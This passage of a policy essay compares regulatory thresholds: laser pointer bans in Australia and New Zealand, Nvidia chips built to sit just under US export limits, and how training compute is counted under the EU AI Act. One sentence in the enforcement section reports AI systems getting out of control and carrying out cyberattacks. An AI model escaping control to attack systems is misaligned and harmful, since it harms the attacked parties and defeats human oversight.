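The United States never introduced a ban like Australia's and continued to allow pointers of up to 5 mW. If Australia's ban reduced strikes, Australia should have done better than the United States after 2008. The table adjusts for population using figures from LaserPointerSafety.com, which counted one report for every 31,000 Australians and one for every 87,000 Americans in 2011. For later years, the adjustment uses a US population 14 times Australia's and 70 times New Zealand's. The American and New Zealand counts come from the New Zealand Ministry of Health.

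| Year | Reports, Australia | Reports, New Zealand | Reports, United States | Australia per head (US = 1) | New Zealand per head (US = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 733 | 97 | 3,591 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 2015 | 502 | 87 | 7,346 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2016 | 544 | 133 | 7,398 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2017 | 541 | 173 | 6,753 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

LaserPointerSafety.com concludes that the restrictions did not help in Australia, because reports rose after the ban and the rate per head ended up about the same as the American one. But Australia's rate was nearly three times the American rate in 2011 and about the same in 2015, so Australia improved relative to the United States. These figures are weak evidence that the ban worked after a delay, though they could as easily be used to argue for that as against it. The source of the Australian figures changed between those years, and about half of the American jump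 in 2015 came from better reporting. Without that half, Australia's rate in 2015 would still have been about a quarter higher than the American one.

The first years after the ban are no clearer. American reports of laser strikes roughly quadrupled between 2007–08 and 2010–11, when calendar years are averaged to match Australia's July-to-June years. The Australian transport department's count rose by only 28%, which makes the ban look quite successful. But LaserPointerSafety.com found that the Airservices count rose at about the same pace as the American one from 2007 to 2012, which suggests the ban had no effect. It's hard to choose between these results without knowing why the two Australian counts differ.

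American reports have also varied widely while the 5 mW limit stayed the same, falling to 5,663 in 2018 and reaching 13,304 in 2023. FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026) gives 10,994 for 2025, down 14% from the year before. *FAA says laser strikes on aircraft fell for the third consecutive year* (Washenko, 2026), published in September, gives 4,470 for 2026 so far. The number of flights also matters. In 2020 American reports rose by 10% while passenger and cargo flights fell by 38%, so the rate per flight rose by more than three quarters. If reports can double or halve without any change in the limit, a change of a few hundred in Australia is poor evidence about a limit's effect.

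Britain also managed without an import ban like Australia's, at least in the early years. Its authorities prosecuted suppliers using official advice that the public shouldn't have pointers above Class 2, and persuaded large British websites to stop selling them. British airports reported 989 strikes in 2017 and 775 in 2018. The 2017 rate per person was about three quarters of the American rate, and lower than the rate in either Australia or New Zealand. The CAA, the British aviation regulator, puts the usual number of reports at about 1,400 a year, but this may include strikes on British aircraft abroad, which the airport figures leave out.

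Australia and New Zealand banned strong pointers partly because they already had many strikes, so high rates would go with bans even if bans did nothing. This pattern therefore does not mean that bans make the problem worse.

### New Zealand's ban and its yearly reviews

New Zealand set the same limit as Australia and kept better records. From March 2014 it restricted the import, sale and acquisition of pointers above 1 mW, and a few months later it became an offence to have one in a public place without a reasonable excuse. The Ministry of Health then published a review each year with figures for seizures, local advertisements and laser strikes.

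Open sales fell sharply. In two months of 2009, before the ban, people bought 120 pointers on the auction site Trade Me that were strong enough to cause permanent eye damage. In the first year of the ban, the ministry counted about 262 listings there for pointers it considered too strong, and in the second year it counted 48. The number rose to 91 in 2018–19 and then fell again. The true number was probably higher, because some sellers still understated their pointers' power.

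Laser strikes, by contrast, rose overall. There were 110 in 2013, 102 in 2014 and 87 in 2015, but 133 in 2016, 173 in 2017 and 238 in 2018. The counts vary slightly between sources, and the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand has also given 161 for 2017. Three months after the ban began, the responsible minister cited early data showing that strikes had levelled off, Scoop reported. But they had already levelled off before the ban. The ministry's impact statement gives 100 reports for 2011 and 102 for 2012, and says that the rise may have been ending.

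Strikes then fell to 142 in 2020, when there were far fewer flights because of the pandemic, and de Jong (2023) gives 111 for 2021 and 112 for 2022. But New Zealand recorded 261 strikes in the first nine months of 2024, more than in any full year before the pandemic.

The seizures suggest that people could still get strong pointers by buying them abroad. In 2016–17, 40 of the 51 pointers seized by New Zealand's customs service came from travellers returning from Bali or Thailand. The ministry notes that strong pointers are unregulated and widely available in South East Asia, and says it has no control over foreign websites. The import rules also cover pointers bought abroad, so buying one there isn't displacement. But buyers could switch from a local website that the ministry checked every week to sellers it couldn't reach. The customs service asked arriving passengers about pointers and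 looked for them in the post, but didn't specifically target them.

The chance of punishment was also small. New Zealand police prosecuted ten people for having a strong pointer in public between 2015–16 and 2020–21 and warned another 20, while pilots reported about 1,000 strikes in roughly the same period. American figures are similar. From 2005 to 2013, police made 134 arrests for 17,725 reported strikes, or fewer than one per hundred.

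New Zealand's experience makes it hard to defend the ban as a way of reducing strikes. Local listings fell by about 80% and stayed low, yet strikes more than doubled within four years. Strikes might have risen even faster without the ban, and some of the increase may reflect better reporting. But if the number of strikes depended mainly on local supply, such a large fall in listings should have had some visible effect.

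The ban may have done more to prevent eye injuries. New Zealand's public accident insurer accepted 100 claims for laser pointer injuries in the 11 years to May 2012, which cost NZ$9,438 in total. There is no matching figure for the years after the ban, and the Australian review doesn't count eye injuries.

### The Australian government's verdict in 2012

In a March 2012 review, Customs concluded that the ban "has not yet reduced the number of aircraft incidents" and recommended keeping it. It expected strikes to fall in the long term as fewer strong pointers went on sale. It argued that repealing the ban would make pointers easier to get, would probably lead to more strikes, and would annoy the states that restricted possession. The government office responsible for regulatory quality rated the review as adequate, according to the Australian Customs and Border Protection Service's *Restrictions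 on the importation of hand held laser pointers*.

The case for keeping the ban is better than it looks from the strike figures alone, mainly because the ban was cheap. Customs spent about A$52,000 setting it up. Detecting and destroying the first year's pointers cost about A$175,000, or A$14 each, and the importers Customs surveyed reported no extra costs apart from their time. At that price, the ban could be worth keeping even if it prevented only a few injuries or strikes. It was also reasonable to take into account the pointers people already owned. Customs pointed out that nobody could tell whether a given strike involved a pointer from before the ban.

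The argument about supply is weaker. Customs cited the large number of seizures as a reason to keep the ban, but if the estimates from Wheatley's purchases are even roughly right, it was seizing 5 to 8% of the prohibited pointers. Repeal would have let those in as well, a small addition to the hundreds of thousands already arriving. Supply would have grown much more only if the ban had been deterring people from buying or selling pointers, and Customs had no figures on those people. Customs also considered only two options, keeping the ban or repealing it. Wheatley later suggested involving manufacturers and the websites where people buy pointers.

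Customs was reviewing its own work, and it set no date or level by which strikes should have fallen. Its explanation about old pointers was plausible in 2012 but became less so over time, since few cheap pointers from before July 2008 can still have been working in 2017. Strikes fell after the review, from 733 in 2011 to 541 in 2017, as Customs had predicted. But part of that fall may come from the change of source, and no later seizure totals or large set of test purchases show that strong pointers had become harder to get.

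## AI chips designed to fit under US export limits

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, has repeatedly designed chips for Chinese customers that were actually below the limit in force at the time, whereas sellers of laser pointers mostly met Australia's limit by changing what they claimed about the product. The export limits apply to hardware rather than training runs, but they are still a close precedent for compute thresholds because they are based on computing capacity and restrict a large, well-advised company that can plan around a numerical limit.

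### The two conditions of October 2022

In 2022, the US Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which restricts a chip only if it meets two conditions. The first is a processing performance of 4,800 or more, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Including the bits adjusts for the fact that chips handle shorter numbers faster. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

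The second condition was a bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), where bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, which is why the White House targeted fast connections (Fortune, 2023). By default, the Bureau would refuse most licence applications, so the rule was close to a ban for Chinese buyers.

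The Bureau seems to have drawn both limits around the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip until 2022. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

That is 4% above the performance limit, and the A100's bandwidth is exactly 600 GB/s.

Since a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering either figure. It lowered the bandwidth and kept the processing performance the same. Lee (2022), in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, found a Chinese distributor listing the new A800 at 400 GB/s, and Nvidia gives the same figure in its data sheet for a workstation version. The government had told Nvidia in late August that the A100 would need a licence, and the company said that the A800 went into production in the third quarter, so the change took about two months at most. Nvidia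 also said that the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, which matters because the rule also covers chips that a buyer could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s.

The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. To get below the limit of 4,800, Nvidia would have had to cut the H100's processing performance of about 15,800 by 70%. It reduced the bandwidth instead, which left the processing performance intact. TechPowerUp reported a bandwidth of 300 GB/s for the H800, compared with 600 GB/s for the plug-in card version of the H100. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, later described its H800s as running at 400 GB/s instead of 900, so the figure apparently depended on the version.

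Neither chip was just below the 600 GB/s limit. The A100 has twelve links of 50 GB/s each, so Nvidia could have kept eleven and sold a legal chip with 550 GB/s. It is unclear why Nvidia chose 400 GB/s instead. A search for chips just below the limit would have missed the A800. The evidence that Nvidia designed the A800 to fit the rule is that it already had an otherwise identical chip, the A100, with higher bandwidth.

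### What DeepSeek did with the H800

DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. According to the company's technical report, it trained the model on 2,048 H800s and used 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with every chip running. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the smaller number goes into the standard estimate of training compute. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is:

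6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

In DeepSeek's own tests the model was about level with the leading American models of the time, such as GPT-4o.

Dividing the compute by the chip-hours gives about 330 trillion useful operations per second for each permitted H800. That is slightly more than the theoretical peak of 312 trillion for the A100, the chip the Bureau had set out to stop.

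The reduced bandwidth did make the chips less suitable for training large models. Wayne Lam, an analyst whom Lee interviewed, called the A800 a clear downgrade for a data centre that uses thousands of chips together, and TechPowerUp expected the H800 to train large models more slowly than the H100. According to DeepSeek's report, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 solely to move data, and designed the model so that each token needed parameters from at most four machines. Some of this work would have been necessary with H100s too, because the traffic between machines runs over a separate network that the limit did not affect. The limit therefore probably accounts for only part of the 15% of each chip that DeepSeek gave up, though this figure leaves out the engineers' time.

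A year after the first rule, the Bureau concluded that the chips below the limit could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It restricted those chips too in November 2023, but the ones already in China stayed there, much as old laser pointers remained in Australian homes after the import ban. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on H800s, came out more than a year after the United States had stopped exporting them.

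### A new unit and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the bandwidth condition. (One of its replies to public comments states that the Bureau kept the condition, but the new limits contain no bandwidth figure.) CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around bandwidth. A processing performance of 4,800 was now enough on its own to require a licence, so both the A800 and the H800 needed one.

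Dropping the bandwidth condition created a new risk that buyers would get the same total performance from a larger number of weaker chips, each below 4,800. The Bureau therefore added performance density as a criterion, which is a chip's processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. An 800 mm² chip with a performance of 2,000 has a density of 2.5, and the rule doesn't cover it. If a designer fits the same performance into 400 mm², the density doubles to 5 and the rule applies. Dividing a powerful chip into quarters doesn't lower its density, although chips with a performance below 1,600 are exempt whatever their density. A buyer can still build a large system from low-density chips, but it needs much more silicon per operation, and silicon is expensive to make.

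The rule has two levels for data-centre chips. Exporters need a licence for chips with a performance of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more if the density is at least 5.92. Chips below those limits fall into the second level if they have a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. For these, the exporter only has to notify the Bureau, which then has 25 days to object.

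Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a performance of 2,368, or 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. It measures about 814 mm², so its density is 2.9, or 9% below the limit of 3.2. Nvidia could therefore sell it without even notifying the Bureau. These figures are hard to explain unless Nvidia designed the chip to fit the rule.

| Chip | Processing performance | Other regulated figure | Limits then in force | Export to China |
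|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s between chips | 4,800 and 600 GB/s (2022) | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s between chips | 4,800 and 600 GB/s (2022) | Free |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 600 or 900 GB/s between chips | 4,800 and 600 GB/s (2022) | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 300 or 400 GB/s between chips | 4,800 and 600 GB/s (2022) | Free |
| H20 | 2,368 | density 2.9 | 2,400 with density 1.6, or 1,600 with density 3.2 (2023) | Free until April 2025 |
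| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s from memory | 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s (2026) | Case-by-case licence |

The revised limit reduced the performance of the chips available to buyers far more than the first one had. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing performance. If DeepSeek had used H20s and kept them equally busy, it would have needed about 13,700 of them to train its model in the same 57 days.

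But Nvidia made up some of the loss in the speed of communication between chips, which the rule no longer counted, and in memory speed, which it had never counted. The H20 has the full 900 GB/s between chips and reads from its own memory at 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Memory speed matters most when a finished model is writing an answer, because the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token. This made the H20 good for running models, though it was poor for training them. Nvidia kept the chip's performance under the limit and shifted value to something the limit didn't measure, which is a form of displacement. Chinese companies wanted the chip, and Nvidia reported US$4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in April 2025, even though the government stopped the sales before the quarter was over.

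### Licences and reversals since 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence. According to Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth between chips, or a combination of the two. The government had again changed what it measured, this time to quantities on which the H20 performed well. Nvidia took a charge of US$4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. A product designed to fit just under a limit may have few other customers, leaving its maker with heavy losses when the limit changes.

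Three months later the government allowed the sales to resume, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the US government received 25%, according to the legal news service JD Supra. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, could sell its MI325X on the same terms.

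The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January. Exporters still need a licence, but the Bureau now decides case by case for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has a performance of about 15,800. The MI325X comes to about 20,900, less than 1% below the limit, but unlike the H20 it was not designed to fit, since AMD launched it in 2024, more than a year before the limit existed. The Bureau fitted the limit to the chip, which makes the MI325X a case of incidental compliance.

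The 2026 rule also makes a repeat of the H20 difficult. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the Bureau published it, so a new model designed to score 20,999 would not qualify. Applicants must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and exports of a model to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Because the tests take place in the United States, chips made in Taiwan must go there first, and the government charges a 25% tariff on them on arrival.

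Few H200s have reached Chinese data centres, and by 2026 the main obstacle was the Chinese government. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July. The internet companies ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips the United States allowed each company had to stay outside mainland China.

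Nvidia sold US$2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, who gave no reason for stopping. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China, which wants to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large imports. Nvidia has left sales of licensed chips to China out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

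### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Some Chinese buyers got chips above the limit anyway. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least US$160 million worth of H100s and H200s using false shipping papers. In a related case, prosecutors said people in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. This resembled the pointer sellers' false declarations, except that middlemen rather than the manufacturer supplied the false labels.

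Court cases show that AI chips are smuggled on a large scale, but they do not establish the total. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The US government evidently considers the problem serious. In November 2026 it extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

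Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in a foreign data centre. This avoided the limit on shipments without any need to lie about the chips. The Bureau noted in 2023 that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad. The November 2026 rule addresses this with another unit, the total processing performance that a data centre provides to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides these companies with more than 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the aim is to stop remote computing from getting round the existing restrictions.

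To keep operators from staying under 12 million by splitting their customers between two buildings, the rule adds together the capacity of data centres that share work over a network. Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to know whether other operators will settle at 750 chips.

### Why Nvidia redesigned its chips

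For both conditions in the 2022 rule, the Bureau used the highest figure for a chip's speed that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. Such a rule would have been useless for laser pointers, since nearly every seller claimed 1 mW, but it was reasonable for AI chips because customers pay for speed. Nvidia has a strong incentive to advertise its chips at their full speed, and buyers who spend millions on them will measure what they get. If the H800 had secretly run at 900 GB/s, engineers would soon have known, including those in the United States.

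Nvidia also had a lot to lose. It has a known address, published accounts and products that the Bureau can identify by name. A deliberate breach of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to US$1 million for each violation, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of the sale. Someone selling A$10 laser pointers on eBay risks much less and can open another seller account.

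Redesigning a chip to meet the limit honestly also cost little at first and was profitable. Nvidia expected about US$400 million in quarterly sales from the chips that the 2022 rule affected, and it could keep much of that business by reducing one specification on a chip it already made. Lam thought this made "ample business sense". Even the H20, with 85% of the processing performance removed, was worth selling because Nvidia would otherwise have sold nothing in China. Few developers would cut a training run that far just to avoid extra regulatory duties.

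The smugglers dealt in the same chips under the same limits, but their position was closer to that of the pointer sellers. They couldn't redesign the chips and profited by delivering them at full strength, which was cheapest to do under a false label.

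## The EU's 10^25 threshold and how training compute is counted

American export officials can identify a chip by its model name and look up its speed. The EU's AI Act instead sets a threshold for the number of operations used to train a model, which can't be seen in the finished product. Whether a model is over the threshold therefore depends on which operations the developer has to count and how accurately it can count them.

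### A presumption that either side can challenge

Article 51 of the Act creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A model belongs to the class if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". That is hard to establish for a new model, so a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities unless its provider, usually the company that developed it, can show otherwise. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials apply the article. They don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

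Some duties start well below 10^25 FLOP. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, heavier duties also apply, covering testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. Developers who release models under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the documentation, but they lose that exemption above 10^25, so crossing the threshold adds slightly more to their obligations than to those of other developers.

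A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Providers usually know before the model crosses it, because they have to reserve computing capacity before a large run. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25. In the notice, the provider gives the figure to two significant digits and describes how it was calculated. A developer that plans to use 9.5 × 10^24 has to keep monitoring its compute but doesn't have to notify the Commission, so the Commission can't tell from the notices whether models are clustering just below the threshold.

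The provider can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores showing that the model won't match the leading models. It can't rely on safety measures, because the European Commission considers that a model with safeguards still carries the risk they are meant to reduce. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end only if it accepts the arguments.

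Officials also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, and the standard for "most advanced" rises as AI improves. A rebuttal is therefore most likely to succeed for a developer whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and is well behind the leaders. This developer also has the strongest reason to shrink its run. It could submit a rebuttal instead, but cutting the run by a tenth takes less paperwork and doesn't depend on an official's decision.

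Staying below 10^25 does not guarantee an exemption, because the Commission can still designate a model if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Read literally, Article 51 covers any model that matches the most advanced ones, regardless of compute, but for now only the compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify.

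Nvidia could ship the H20 freely as long as its figures were below the published limits, but a developer with a leading model trained on 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP can't be sure that staying under the EU's threshold will avoid the obligations that apply above it. Staying under is therefore a poor strategy for developers of the best models and mainly suits those whose models are a little behind.

### Enforcement since August 2026

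The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for failing to notify it of a model, and can still designate that model.

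The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for certain high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It also banned apps that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Neither change concerns the rules for general-purpose models, which the EU began enforcing on the planned date, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports.

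The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes questions about protecting models from theft, access for outside testers and monitoring after release, and copyright requests to more than 30 companies. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and can be fined for ignoring that.

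In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI systems got out of control and carried out cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases.

None of these accounts mentions a dispute over a compute figure. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. After a summer of security incidents, they probably have more urgent work than rechecking a developer's compute count.

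### Which operations count

The threshold applies to the cumulative compute used for training. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines also settle some specific cases.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, and any later training by the same developer | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training material written by a model), including what the developer discards | Yes |
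| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "teacher" model from whose outputs the new model learns | No |
| Training reward models, which score the new model's answers during training | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

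Excluding safety tests is sensible, because they don't make a model more capable and counting them would give developers near the limit a reason to test less. Excluding public synthetic data is a practical concession, since a developer that collects text from the internet often can't tell which of it a model wrote. The exclusions for teacher models and reward models are harder to reconcile with the general rule, because both contribute to what the model can do. The Commission notes that the list may change.

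Unlike the American chip rules, the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training therefore finishes sooner but declares the same total.

### Two estimates and a 30% margin

Providers can estimate the total from their hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second and U the share of that peak the chips achieved on average. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. With the chips at half their peak, the result is:

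370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The 50% is the Commission's assumption. At 35%, the same chip-hours would give 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Only the developer knows the true share. An outsider would have to guess it, even with every invoice for the chips.

The other method estimates compute from the model's design, usually as six operations per parameter per token. The guidelines offer that formula only for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 operations instead of 3.3 × 10^24 and wrongly place the model far over the limit.

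Providers can estimate training compute by any method, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The European Commission allows this margin because a developer may have to make the estimate before training is complete. A developer can therefore honestly report 9.9 × 10^24 for a run that used up to 1.29 × 10^25. A developer that reports 1.4 × 10^25 may have used only 9.8 × 10^24.

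Anyone with a data sheet could check that Nvidia's H20 was just below the American limit, but nobody could establish such a small margin for a training run. A developer with two defensible estimates, 9.8 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25, has a reason to report the lower one. If it doesn't believe that figure, it is making a false declaration, but officials would find this almost impossible to prove. The uncertainty in these estimates also makes it harder to detect clustering just below 10^25 statistically.

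### A model on both sides of the limit

Take the model from earlier with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Pretraining it takes 9 × 10^24 operations. Now suppose that 2 trillion of those tokens are private synthetic text written by the developer's larger model, which has 200 billion parameters. The larger model wrote 4 trillion tokens, and the developer threw away the worse half. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter:

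2 × (200 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

If the larger model was itself trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took another 2.4 × 10^25.

| What the developer includes | Total in FLOP | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and the synthetic text it kept | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and all the synthetic text | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |
| All of this and the larger model's training | 3.46 × 10^25 | Yes |

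Under the Commission's rules, the third total applies, so the developer has to notify. The model is over the limit only because that total includes the compute used to generate the discarded text, which the model never trained on. If the developer had published the synthetic text before training on it, the total would apparently fall back to 9 × 10^24, but competitors would also have the text. And because 1.06 × 10^25 is only 6% above the limit, a different but equally honest estimate could put the model below it.

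In this example, the developer may gain little from keeping the smaller model out of the class. The larger model is far above the threshold, so if it is on the European market, the developer already has to meet the additional duties for it and has staff and procedures in place. A developer might instead keep the larger model in-house. The guidelines treat an internal model as on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, but it is unclear whether generating training text for another model would qualify.

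### Companies that modify another developer's model

Under the guidelines, a company that further trains a model someone else has released becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original is in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too, and the company has to notify the European Commission. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 for models in that class and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large.

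The rule seems to leave a small gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company doesn't become a provider because it has added only 22% of the original compute, which is less than a third. The first company stays at 9 × 10^24 because, under the guidelines, only development that it carries out or commissions counts as its own. The same can happen with any original model above 7.5 × 10^24, since adding just under a third can bring the total to 10^25. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide such a case differently.

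### Getting more capability from less counted compute

Some techniques raise a model's capability without a matching rise in counted compute, so they could be a route to displacement. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats them as legal gaps and proposes a correction for each. Epoch AI, a research organisation, discusses many of the same techniques in an essay written with staff of Google DeepMind, whose parent company is subject to these rules. The essay recommends research into better measures, wider use of capability tests, and rules for particular applications or for whole companies.

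| Technique | Does the EU count it? | Specific correction proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | Yes for the original developer; for others only above one third | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Distillation (training a model on another's outputs) | The student's training, but not the teacher's | Allow for savings of up to about ten times |
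| Enlarging an existing model | Yes, including the compute behind the parameters it takes over | Allow for savings of 20–76% |
| Synthetic data | Yes, unless it is public | None |
| Extra computation for each answer | No | Include it in the calculation |

Fine-tuning was a gap mainly in the American executive order of 2023, which did not specify whether it counted. A developer could have trained a model to just below the limit and called the rest of the training fine-tuning. Counting all of it, as the EU does, closes this gap for the original developer. Pistillo and Villalobos object that most fine-tuning is trivial, typically less than 1% of the pretraining cost, and that regulators can't follow the tens of thousands of modified models online. They therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that measurably improves a model. They assume that loss falls with compute raised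 to the power 0.15 and that a 2% fall is the smallest that stands out from random variation. The compute then has to grow by a factor of:

0.98^(-1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The calculation treats all training compute as equally productive, and reasoning models have since shown that it isn't. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with additional training in working through problems. Epoch AI estimates that this training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, yet the score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 50% to 95%. OpenAI has not published the compute, and o1 also spends longer on each answer, so the training doesn't account for the whole gain. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reasoning training used a fifth as much compute as pretraining and raised the score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. A 15% rule would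 not have covered the training behind o1. The EU's one-third rule would not cover training on the scale of R1-Zero's if one company did it on another's model.

Distillation is the largest gap in the EU's count. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. But savings vary widely, and Pistillo and Villalobos show experiments in which the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary ones, a factor of 2.5. Multiplying every student's compute by ten would therefore give far too high a figure for many models. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure savings. Adding the teacher's whole training compute to each student's would be just as crude, since one teacher can be used to train many students. The developer may also not know the teacher's compute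 if the teacher is a competitor's model.

Developers have good reason to distil even without a threshold, because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta used a larger model as the teacher for its mid-sized and small Llama 4 models. A distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore more likely to reflect incidental compliance than displacement, although the regulator misses the same capability either way.

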